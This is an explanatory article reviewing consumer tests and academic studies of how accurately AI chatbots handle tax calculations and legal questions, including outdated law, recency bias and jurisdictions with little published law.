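In 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tested the chatbots inside TurboTax and H&R Block, two leading US tax preparation products. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, reported that in his test the chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant responses, counted together, up to 50% of the time.

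Fowler asked where a daughter at college in another state should file. The Trusted Professional's *Tech Columnist* reports that TurboTax's chatbot replied with irrelevant advice about credits and extensions. Futurism's *Taxation Without Representation* reports that H&R Block's chatbot said she should file in both states, when she needed to file only where she had earned income. H&R Block's chatbot also said that the IRS had given no guidance on a type of cryptocurrency transaction, but Fowler found that the agency had stated its position.

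These results are too old to describe current products, but assistants can still make mistakes on the same kind of question. One of NerdWallet's fictional filers was a student in Massachusetts with a summer job in New York, and in one chat an assistant confused the state where the student attended college with the state where the student worked.

Companies have since taken different approaches to using AI for taxes. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) quotes a vice president at Intuit, which owns TurboTax, who said language models can't yet process taxes, "certainly not complicated taxes". TurboTax instead uses AI to guide people through its software. In April 2026, Perplexity launched an agent that drafts tax returns, according to *Taxes news and trends* (PYMNTS, 2026).

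### What the Loyola study tested

According to a Bloomberg article quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Robots Will Probably Mess Up Your Tax Return* (2026), researchers at Loyola University Chicago asked language models how much of a home sale is exempt from capital gains tax, and the models failed two-thirds of the time. The statistic spread widely in March 2026, and Shibu repeated it as a failure on "a simple tax question".

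The study is almost certainly *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency in the Internal Revenue Code* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025). It comes from Loyola, dates from November 2025, concerns the home-sale exemption and reports an accuracy of 33%. The researchers asked GPT-4o to find a drafting flaw in the statute that the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified, not to work out how much of a sale is exempt.

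Under section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, a married couple can exclude up to $500,000 of gain if they meet certain conditions. Otherwise their limit is the sum of what each spouse could exclude alone, up to $250,000 each. A couple who have to sell early, for example because of a new job, get a reduced limit based on "whichever is applicable", but the statute doesn't make clear which of the two limits applies. In the test case, the husband had owned the home since 1996 and the wife had lived there for only a year when they sold it. The paper gives $500,000 on one reading and $375,000 on the other.

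The researchers gave ChatGPT the text of the section and three prompts, running each once. The first asked for any inconsistencies, the second hinted that two rules might conflict, and the third quoted the phrase at fault. ChatGPT found the flaw only with the third prompt. So "two-thirds of the time" means that one model, which was already old, failed on two prompts out of three. It had the same success rate on a second set of prompts that also included the rules as computer code.

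IRS regulations have since settled the ambiguity in favour of adding up each spouse's limit, so a chatbot could miss the flaw in the statute and still tell a couple the right amount. The study didn't measure how often that happens. It also didn't test search, because the researchers supplied the statute.

Yadamsuren's follow-up article, *Transitioning Tax Law into Computational Systems*, describes a system in which a language model turns a person's description into structured facts, and fixed rules then determine how much gain is exempt. The system gave correct and consistent results in 77 scenarios drawn from official guidance. But scenarios like these state the relevant facts clearly, so they are an easy test of the only step that still depends on the language model.

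### A worked calculation

The Finance Buff, a personal finance blog by Harry Sit, published a calculation detailed enough to show where each chatbot went wrong. The task was to work out the 2026 federal income tax for Jill, who is single and 63. She receives $30,000 from Social Security, $10,000 in interest and pension withdrawals, $37,000 in qualified dividends and long-term capital gains, and $1,000 in tax-exempt interest from municipal bonds. She pays $4,400 into a health savings account and gives $1,500 in cash to charity.

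The correct answer is about $1,640:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income used to test her benefits | $15,000 (half the benefits) + $10,000 + $37,000 + $1,000 − $4,400 | $58,600 |
| Taxable benefits | $4,500 + 85% × ($58,600 − $34,000) | $25,410 |
| Adjusted gross income | $25,410 + $10,000 + $37,000 − $4,400 | $68,010 |
| Taxable income | $68,010 − $16,100 standard deduction − $1,000 for the donation | $50,910 |
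| Tax on ordinary income of $13,910 | 10% × $12,400 + 12% × $1,510 | $1,421 |
| Tax on dividends and gains | 15% × ($50,910 − $49,450) | $219 |
| Total | $1,421 + $219 | $1,640 |

The donation rule is the newest part. From 2026, people who take the standard deduction can also deduct cash gifts to charity, up to $1,000 for a single person.

Sit used the free versions of four chatbots with their reasoning modes on and told them to use only 2026 tax amounts from official IRS sources. After the first answers, Sit mentioned hearing about a new deduction for donations and asked the chatbots to check it. Sit also told ChatGPT that another model had a different figure for the taxable benefits.

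| Chatbot | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Mini | $325 | $1,640 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Extended | $1,910 | $1,640 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $1,910 | $1,411 |
| Grok 4.20 Expert | $1,910 | $1,411 |

Claude, Gemini and Grok all answered $1,910 because of the same lookup error. Without the $1,000 deduction for donations, Jill's taxable income is $51,910 and the remaining steps give exactly $1,910, so the three models must have used the right 2026 thresholds and done the arithmetic correctly. The instruction to use official amounts didn't help because the models already treated donations as non-deductible for people who take the standard deduction, which made them less likely to look up the rule.

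ChatGPT's answer of $325, which would have led Jill to underpay by $1,315, came from a mistake about how much of the Social Security is taxable. If its other steps were correct, it counted only about $13,750 or $14,750 of the benefits as taxable (depending on whether it allowed the donation) instead of $25,410. The formula is complicated, but its thresholds have been the same for decades, so ChatGPT probably misapplied the rule rather than failing to find the latest version.

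Gemini and Grok reached $1,411 by applying the new deduction at the wrong step. They subtracted the donation before calculating the taxable benefits, which also reduced those benefits by $850. Sit notes that many human sources make the same mistake by calling the deduction "above the line", meaning that it reduces adjusted gross income. One of the blog's readers asked Grok for the legal authority and reported that Grok cited the statute but didn't dismiss the tax professionals who contradicted the statute. Searching more widely could easily have made the answer worse in this case.

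The second answers are better than most users would get, because Sit knew which rule was missing. Someone who compared the first answers would have suspected the $325, but would probably have trusted the $1,910 that three chatbots gave. Several models can have the same outdated information, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is right.

Sit asked one question and doesn't treat the result as a ranking. The chatbots could evidently search, since Sit says ChatGPT and Claude found more reliable sources than the other two.

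### Whole tax returns

The Star's *A word to the wise*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a test of chatbots on complete federal tax returns. The Times gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight fictional cases from training materials by the tax-filing company TaxSlayer. On average, the chatbots missed the correct refund or tax bill by more than $2,000.

The article doesn't give scores for individual chatbots or cases, or the number of correct returns, so the average could come from many moderate errors or a few very large ones. The same chatbots did well when the Times asked them to answer simple tax questions or explain a complex form in plain language.

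The chatbots also did better when the Times used the most advanced models and sorted every fact by the IRS document it belonged to. Sorting the facts is a large part of applying tax law, so the testers had already done much of that task in these trials. Ordinary tax software sorts facts by asking questions, such as whether a person has children in day care, and putting the answers on the right forms. Even with all the necessary forms, the chatbots got some calculations wrong.

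At least one chatbot, Claude, had web access. In one case, it identified a missing IRS form, downloaded it and calculated the correct refund. It made many errors in other cases, including calculating a refund that was too low. The article doesn't report the search settings of the other three chatbots.

The Times attributes the errors to language models predicting likely words instead of following fixed rules. Marcus (2026), in *Don't trust Generative AI to do your taxes*, takes this as support for a long-standing criticism of the technology. Jill's calculation is some evidence against the Times's explanation, because $1,910 and $1,411 are both exactly right under the rules the models applied. But her case is one short problem, and a return can involve dozens of forms that depend on one another.

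Small error rates matter more on a long return. Dakota Free Press quotes Dave Haase, founder of the tax software company Juno, as saying that 99% accuracy means a mistake on every return. That exaggerates only slightly. If a return has 100 entries, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The optimists in the Times article hope that chatbots will find and correct such errors by using software that checks a draft return against IRS rules, as they already do with computer code.

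### When researchers supply the law

Researchers can test how well a model applies the law, separately from how well it finds it, by putting the relevant law in the prompt. *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2023), an early study of this kind, found that GPT-4 answered multiple-choice tax questions more accurately when given the relevant legal text. Weaker models benefited less consistently.

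*Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six newer models on 91 short US tax cases. Each model received the applicable statute, so it didn't need to search. It had to return a single figure for the tax due, or no figure if the facts didn't determine the amount.

The researchers then removed a necessary number, such as a person's income, from 78 cases and inserted a contradictory fact into another 108. Finally, they asked the same models to check the facts for problems instead of calculating the tax.

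| Model | Tax within 1% | Tax within 10% | Gave no figure when facts conflicted | Found the conflict when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.9% | 96.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90.1% | 93.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 91.6% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.3% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6% | 29.7% | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 77.2% |

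The study's main accuracy measure allows an error of 10%, which is generous for tax. In one case the correct answer is $6,621, so any figure from about $5,959 to $7,283 would pass. The 1% column is closer to what a taxpayer needs, and the first four models still scored between 81% and 90% on it. But the cases have been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so badly, were also the only two models that answered without reasoning step by step. The study can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models. The single-number format may also have lowered the two scores by leaving no room to show working. With its reasoning mode on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every step of Jill's calculation right except the donation. That is only one question, but using a reasoning mode for a tax calculation seems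 a sensible precaution.

The results on conflicting facts are more worrying. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately, and the researchers added a sentence saying that they file jointly. GPT-5 mini returned the original answer of $6,621 without mentioning the contradiction, although it identified the contradiction when asked to check the same facts. The four accurate models gave roughly the original answer in 63–76% of the contradictory cases.

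When facts were missing, the models almost never reproduced the original answer, but they didn't always decline to give a figure. Qwen3.7-Plus declined in only 27% of these cases and often answered $0 instead. A person who forgot to mention their income might be pleased with a $0 tax bill and not question it.

Sadowski and Chudziak added a separate check to the calculation and withheld the figure whenever the check found a contradiction. This raised abstention on contradictory cases to 71–83% and lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. The check was much less useful for missing facts, because the models flagged something as missing in 80% of the sound cases. A user can try the same precaution by asking the assistant to look for contradictions before it calculates anything, though the study didn't test this in a consumer app.

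### German tax exams

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *SteuerLLM*, tested models on a harder mix of tasks, using 115 questions from tax law exams at a German university. Without a search tool, the models had to identify the law, apply it and often calculate an amount. The researchers split each reference solution into separate points so that an answer could earn partial credit.

The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, earned 39% of the marks. SteuerLLM, a much smaller model that the team had trained on German tax law, came second with 28%, ahead of GPT-4o-mini with 22%. Students' average scores in the six subject areas ranged from 54% to 63%.

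The paper concludes that average students outperformed every model in all six areas, but in its own figures DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on the fundamentals of tax law and students averaged 57%. The comparison is also rough, because the students and models didn't all answer the same questions.

DeepSeek-R1 scored only 32% on income tax. The income tax questions were long cases that averaged about 47 marks, while those on fundamentals averaged about five. This fits the American tests, in which short questions were easier than full calculations, but the benchmark has only four income tax questions.

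The percentages are also less precise than they look. When three people with a background in tax law independently marked the same 20 points, all three gave the same mark on only three of them. An LLM judge did the main marking, and its scores correlated well with the average of the human marks.

None of the models was a leading commercial system when the paper appeared in February 2026, so the results don't measure how well ChatGPT or Claude currently performs on German tax. They show that specialised training can help a small model outperform some larger ones.

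### Help from the IRS

Americans can use the IRS's free chatbots and voice bots as an alternative to ChatGPT. The IRS counted 25 million sessions with them in the 2025 filing season, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined one of the chatbots in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). That chatbot is for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return, and it gives preprogrammed responses without using generative AI.

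In March 2025 auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found responses that needed improvement in 29 of them (14%). Some had broken links, and others offered a form without explaining how to complete it. Auditors also typed 53 keywords into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either didn't recognise the keyword or gave an insufficient response. It didn't recognise "Debit Card", and for some terms it displayed programming code. The Spanish version had no search box.

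None of the examples in the audit is a false statement of tax law. Users can see most of this chatbot's failures, whereas an assistant can give a wrong tax bill that looks right. But the chatbot can't do the calculation that Jill needs.

Users who need more help can move to a live chat with an IRS employee. TIGTA classified 54% of these chats in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, including those that people abandoned while waiting. Even a "resolved" chat may have ended with a referral to another part of the IRS. The chat records are unreliable, however, and at one point showed one employee handling 603 chats at once.

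The IRS had not measured how accurate its chat services were. The chatbot asks users whether its information was helpful, but officials told the auditors that they don't collect or review this feedback. MeriTalk reports that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful. That figure may come from the agency's other chatbots, since officials said they don't collect feedback from this one. The IRS says it has since fixed the broken links and insufficient responses. Its plans for AI are on hold while it waits for a new Treasury strategy.

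Another TIGTA report (2026) found that IRS walk-in centres did not always give accurate guidance during the 2025 filing season. TIGTA staff made 91 unannounced visits to 82 centres and didn't receive full assistance on 30 of them (33%), according to *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026). Full assistance is a broader standard than a correct answer, so 33% is not an error rate. Researchers would have to put the same questions to ChatGPT and the IRS to find out which serves taxpayers better.

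## Experiments on law that has changed

When the law changes, an assistant can make two opposite errors. It can apply a repealed rule that the model learned in training (staleness), or apply today's rule to older facts (recency bias). Staleness probably explains some of the expired rates in the consumer tests, which mostly detect this error because people usually ask about the present. Recency bias is a greater danger for someone disputing an old tax return or a contract signed years ago.

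### The German test

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) used 312 questions on German statutes to test whether models apply an old rule to events after the law changed, or a new rule to events before it. In one question, a tenant receives notice to leave on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required a signed document until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that relied on the old rule would wrongly answer that the objection is invalid. If the tenant had sent the email in December 2024, a model that applied the new rule would be wrong.

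Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions from successive versions of six statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the Fiscal Code. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and kept 312. They rejected drafts that contained legal errors or had the same result under both versions of the rule.

The questions fall into three categories:

- **Recent amendments (115 questions):** the answer depends on a change after 1 November 2024, which was too late for the training data of ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the two models tested.
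- **One older provision (113 questions):** the facts predate an amendment. For example, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking a judge, five months before the law allowed this.
- **Several provisions (84 questions):** at least one of them applies in an older version. In one case, an auditor's mistake in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, although the current cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

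ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered the questions on older law. Since no model answered questions in all three categories, the scores can't show whether staleness or recency bias is the bigger problem.

Each model answered questions in four settings: without search, with web search, and with two retrieval methods that filtered the law by date. In both methods, software extracted the date from the question and removed every version of the law not in force on that date. One method then retrieved the passages closest in meaning to the question, while the other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose sections. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct conclusion.

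| Questions | Model | No search | Web search | Date filter, closest passages | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendments | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent amendments | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| One older provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| One older provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| One older provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
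| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can reach the right conclusion by luck. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent amendments, but its reasoning was fully correct on none of them. A model would be likely to score below 50% if it applied the old rule to questions where that rule gives the opposite answer.

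The scores without search may also be too low for some models. Their prompt contained instructions to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to decline to answer if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about one older provision.

### Why web search helped less than date filtering

Web search greatly improved both Claude models' scores but changed the other models' by only a few points, slightly lowering ChatGPT-5.2's. In answers on recent amendments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 applied exactly the right version of the law 5% of the time without search and 56% with it, while ChatGPT-5.1 went from 14% to 17%. One reason for the difference may be that searching was optional for the ChatGPT and Claude models. The paper doesn't report how often they searched. DeepSeek had no search tool of its own, so the researchers gave it excerpts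 from Google results.

Web pages also describe a mix of old and new law. A search on the tenant's question could return a 2023 guide that tells tenants to sign a letter, with no sign that the rule has since changed. For a question about older facts, most pages may describe the current rule rather than the earlier one.

Prior and colleagues looked for recency bias by splitting the questions on older law into those before and after October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20–0.24 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the later questions. They found no significant gap in the other settings. They suggest that search engines favour fresh pages, but both groups require superseded law, so the gap could also mean that very old versions are hard to find online. They call their evidence for recency bias mixed.

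Date filtering removes the wrong version of the law before the text reaches the model. In the tenant's case, the software finds the February 2025 date and passes on only the text that accepts an email, so the model doesn't have to detect that the law changed. Both filtered methods beat web search for every model and category. Accuracy differed little between the two methods, but it fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter for a subset of questions.

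These conditions were favourable for a filter because the questions came from the same collection of statutes that the software searched, and their dates were easy for it to recognise. A real tenant might write "last winter" or give no date. Even with the filter, on recent amendments the systems applied exactly the right version of the law 70–75% of the time, and their reasoning was fully correct only 46–51% of the time.

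### Models that know the old law but don't apply it

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose the right version of the law themselves. In 2021 China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other matters, but the old statutes still govern many earlier events. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the old law and half applying the Code.

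Nine models tried to name the provisions that applied in samples of these cases. They received the facts and the claims but not the court's reasoning, and they couldn't search. A provision counted as correct only if the model also chose the right version. The models scored 70–84% on cases under the new law and 1–24% on cases under the old law. Most of the errors (69–94%, depending on the model) came from applying the Code where an older statute governed. Newer models had the same weakness. In a supplementary test, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on old-law cases, at 41%.

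A lack of information about the old law doesn't explain these results. When the researchers showed the nine models a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered correctly 88–100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies.

A general reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively helped most models. On cases governed by the old law, GPT-5.4's accuracy at a low reasoning setting rose from 8% to 44%, while Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy at its highest setting rose only from 1% to 11%. The researchers tested the reminder only on these cases, and it might also lead models to choose the old law when the new law governs.

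Date filtering can also fail under Chinese law, because courts can sometimes apply the Code to events that predate it, for example to fill a gap in the old law. A filter based only on the date of the facts would then remove the version that the court would use.

### Remembering which version was in force

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine tasks involving dates in Chinese law, again without search. The best model was right 60.6% of the time when asked which version of a statute was in force on a given date. Accuracy rose to 92.9% for the best models when the question was whether a particular version was in force on a given date, which is easier because the answer is only yes or no.

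On average, in 85% of the errors on the harder task, the model named the right statute but got the version label wrong, for example by leaving out the year of an amendment. The models were weak at recalling each statute's history, which a good legislation database could supply. The best models handled date arithmetic well, correctly counting the days between two events in a case more than 98% of the time.

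### How much the wrong version matters in real cases

The German reviewers kept only questions whose answer depends on which version of the law applies. Their results therefore show how models perform on such questions, but not how often they arise. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Thailand. It checked 156,650 court decisions and found that 51% cited law that has since changed.

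They then turned decisions from three courts into 1,670 questions, each with the date of the decision. Thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered them twice, once with the text in force on that date and once with today's text. When the law had been amended, using today's text lowered scores by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The whole drop came from the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, not the 331 where it had changed only the wording. For repealed law, which has no current text, scores fell by 0.79 points.

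Giving the models the right text of the law mostly improved their reasoning. It raised their agreement with the court's decision by only 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law. The wrong version is therefore much less likely to change a model's decision in a typical Thai case than the German scores might suggest. However, these models were much weaker than the leading commercial ones, and the stronger ones among them gained more from the right text.

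Date-filtered search also helped less with amended law. It raised scores by 0.11 points over a search of current law, compared with 0.47 points for repealed law. Models that rarely searched gained nothing from it.

### Why Legal Research Bench found no extra difficulty

In Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues found that 28.7% of answers to the 66 questions about whether a rule is still good law were fully correct, slightly above the overall 27.2%. One possible reason is that they told the model to answer as of an explicit date wherever the law may change. The German questions, by contrast, mention the date only as part of the facts.

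The Chinese study offers some support for this explanation, because a reminder about timing greatly improved several models' scores. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) also offers some support. It tested nine models on customs rules in Bangladesh. Some questions stated the relevant date, and in others the model had to work it out from a phrase such as "three years later". With the right documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 75.3% when the date was stated and 59.7% when it had to be worked out. With a search tool that had no date filter, the scores were 66.7% and 32.4%. Eight of the nine models did worse when they had to work out the date with the right documents, and all nine did worse with search. The comparison is only approximate, because the two groups contained different questions and had different marking rules for dates.

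The German questions state their dates clearly enough for simple software to find them, but they don't tell the model to use the date to choose the law. Even when Li's team gave the models a date and asked directly for the version in force, the best model failed about 40% of the time. The Thai questions also gave the date, but models lost marks when they had the wrong text.

The type of question probably matters more. The 66 American questions are about whether a precedent is still valid and how a legal doctrine has developed. A model has to find later court decisions to answer them, and the benchmark gave it a case-law search tool. If the answer date is close to the present, the latest authority is usually the right one, so a preference for new law would cause few errors. In the German questions on older facts, the same preference leads to the wrong answer.

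The American result is also imprecise. The score on questions about the validity of precedent was 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.0% to 38.7%, so these questions could still be somewhat harder than average. The German study doesn't strictly contradict it either, because Prior's team didn't include questions on unchanged law and so couldn't measure whether changed law is harder.

For now, the explicit date is a plausible but partial explanation. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the German questions with an instruction to apply the law in force on the date of the facts. Users can add that instruction anyway, and the Chinese results suggest it would often help.

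When Sobhani's team put a wrong version of a customs rule in the prompt, no model answered more than 28% of the questions correctly, even with the right documents alongside it. People who use AI assistants should therefore be more careful about pasting in a rule they found elsewhere.

### Whether an LLM judge notices an outdated source

A company could use an LLM judge to catch outdated sources before an answer reaches the user. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four judges on answers that cited a document that had been replaced. The documents were internet technical standards instead of laws because the publisher of the standards keeps an exact record of which one replaced which.

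The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old document and the new one. When they also had a correct record of replacements, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

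| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

An incomplete record was therefore worse than none, even though the judges could still see both documents. The judges also missed most of these citations when the record used the accurate wording "no replacement recorded". With a warning that the record was incomplete, three judges caught most of the citations it had made them miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, compared with none without the warning.

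Legal databases can have similar gaps because new amendments take time to appear in them. A date filter that relies on such a database would let the old text through, and a judge using the same database might approve it. But the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in law. The researchers also tried their method on Indian solar power regulations, but the answer key failed their quality checks.

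Legal changes may be harder to spot than replaced technical standards. An amendment often alters only one section of a statute, whereas this test covered only replacements of whole documents. The judges also did best when the old and new documents had nearly identical titles. With no record, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 30 of 33 such replacements, but only 7 of 15 when the titles differed, as they do for China's Contract Law and the Civil Code that replaced it.

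## Questions on which little is published online

An assistant can choose the right version of a law only if its search finds the law. If the tenant with the deposit dispute lived in Guernsey, an island of about 64,000 people with its own legislature and courts, a search for the landlord's duties might return dozens of pages about England and hardly any about Guernsey.

If an assistant finds little about tenancy deposits in Guernsey, it could apply the English rule, which gives landlords 30 days to protect a deposit, because the English pages match everything in the question except the island's name. It could also rely on a single letting agent's article, which will look better supported than it is if other sites have copied it, or on something it remembers from training. The safest reply is to abstain, tell the tenant that it found no reliable Guernsey source, and suggest a local advice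 service.

There is less direct evidence on assistants applying another country's rules than on their use of outdated law. Researchers have measured how accuracy varies between places and how models respond when the right text is missing. Any estimate of how often assistants make this error rests mostly on inference from those results and from single examples, such as the US insurance rules that UK users received in the Which? test.

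### Why some law is hard to find

Small jurisdictions have fewer lawyers, officials and journalists to write about their law. Little may be written about a town's noise ordinance either, even in a large country. Some judgments are behind paywalls, and many trial courts publish few of their decisions. This may be one reason models did poorly on family law in Legal Research Bench. Web searches also can't find practices that officials follow but never publish, such as how readily a tax office waives a late-filing penalty.

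Language adds to the problem. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) describes a legal assistant that runs on a smartphone. The assistant reasons less precisely about law in Bangla because its training data was mainly in English. It also has no court decisions to search, so it can't reliably answer questions that depend on how judges read a statute.

Even law that is online can be hard to find. *Beyond Case Law* gives the example of South Korean fire-safety rules, where an act leaves the details to a decree, a rule and finally a technical standard. A builder's question tends to use the same wording as the act, but the measurement the builder needs is in the standard. About 2% of the provisions contain tables or formulas that exist only as images. In a collection of 4,467 provisions, a keyword search returned 23% of the relevant ones in its top ten results, and the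 best method returned 55%. According to the researchers, commercial search engines often rank pages from before a 2022 reform first, because those pages have had years to accumulate clicks.

### Lower courts and smaller places

Dahl and colleagues asked models from 2023 more than 800,000 legal questions in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), the first large study of this problem. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them and Llama 2 on 88%. The models made the fewest errors on US Supreme Court cases and the most on cases from federal district (trial) courts. These models had no web search and are long out of date, but this pattern would be expected if models learn best the cases that people write about most.

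*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, with local details removed and each problem set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to answer, cite a provision and summarise it, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the law. The paper describes no search tool. The models hallucinated in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Those figures include small slips, such as citing the wrong subsection, and the rates for serious errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%.

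The Sydney results suggest that the weakness was in local law rather than Australian law in general. Models cited the federal Fair Work Act 33 times and were wrong in 39% of those answers. They cited the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times and were wrong every time. On employment problems, the error rate was about the same for Sydney (41%) as for Los Angeles (43%), but on housing problems it was 79% for Sydney and 55% for Los Angeles.

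Curran and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions, but couldn't inspect the training data. Population alone can't explain the results, because the models did worse on London than on Los Angeles, even though England and Wales have about 60 million people and California has 39 million. How a place organises its law may also matter. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, often one of a few big state codes, while those for London cited 78.

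### When the right authority is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested something similar to borrowing a rule. For each question, the model read a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case and chose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged to that case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

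Six language models still picked a holding in 38–86% of the questions where none of the options was correct. When the correct holding was there, they wrongly answered "none of these" less than 8% of the time, so they leaned heavily towards giving an answer. The models were mostly cheap ones on low reasoning settings, without search, and stronger models may make this mistake less often. The most cautious system, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding only 30% of the time, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding.

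An Indian study shows the same tendency in open-ended research. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, asked five chatbots and a recently qualified lawyer for at least five Indian cases relevant to a customer who had found an insect in a drink. The lawyer's cases were real and relevant, but every case the chatbots gave was invented or irrelevant to the facts, including those from Gemini, the only one of the five with internet access.

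The same chatbots did well on tasks that depended less on finding local cases. Fifty law students rated the advice of all five chatbots above the lawyer's, and more of them thought GPT-4's advice came from a human than thought the lawyer's did. A client would therefore have had little reason to doubt the chatbots' research.

Hemrajani suggests that models trained mostly on Western legal texts default to the law of the jurisdictions those texts cover. The study didn't test this explanation, and it covered only one consumer dispute, using models from April 2024. Models of that period also invented American cases, so the result doesn't show that they were worse on Indian law than on American law.

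### What access to the text changes

Giving a model the text of the law can largely make up for a poor memory of it. In *GAIus*, Matak and Chudziak (2025) tested models on 146 multiple-choice questions about the Polish Civil Code from entrance exams for legal apprenticeships. Without search, GPT-4o-mini answered 101 questions correctly but cited the right article for only 46 of those. With a tool that searched the Code, it got both the answer and the article right on 126 questions, compared with 98 for the larger GPT-4o without the tool. In one example, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer and supported it with a quotation from a paragraph that doesn't exist.

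Newer models also struggle to cite the law of less-studied countries from memory. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. On written answers, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness, which measures how well an answer matches an expert's, not the share of answers that are right. Only about half of the legal sources the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong source or didn't exist.

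As with Jill's tax bill, asking several chatbots would often have failed to expose the errors. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly on its own.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues benchmarked 33 current models on 500 Thai legal questions, first without search and then with a tool that searched Thai legislation. Search raised the scores of 27 models by 0.2 to 2.6 points out of 10. The other six did slightly worse, mostly because they rarely or never used the tool. Models that scored lower without search tended to gain more from it, if they used the tool. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 3.79 to 6.39, while the top scorer, Claude Fable 5.1, rose only from 7.40 to 7.78.

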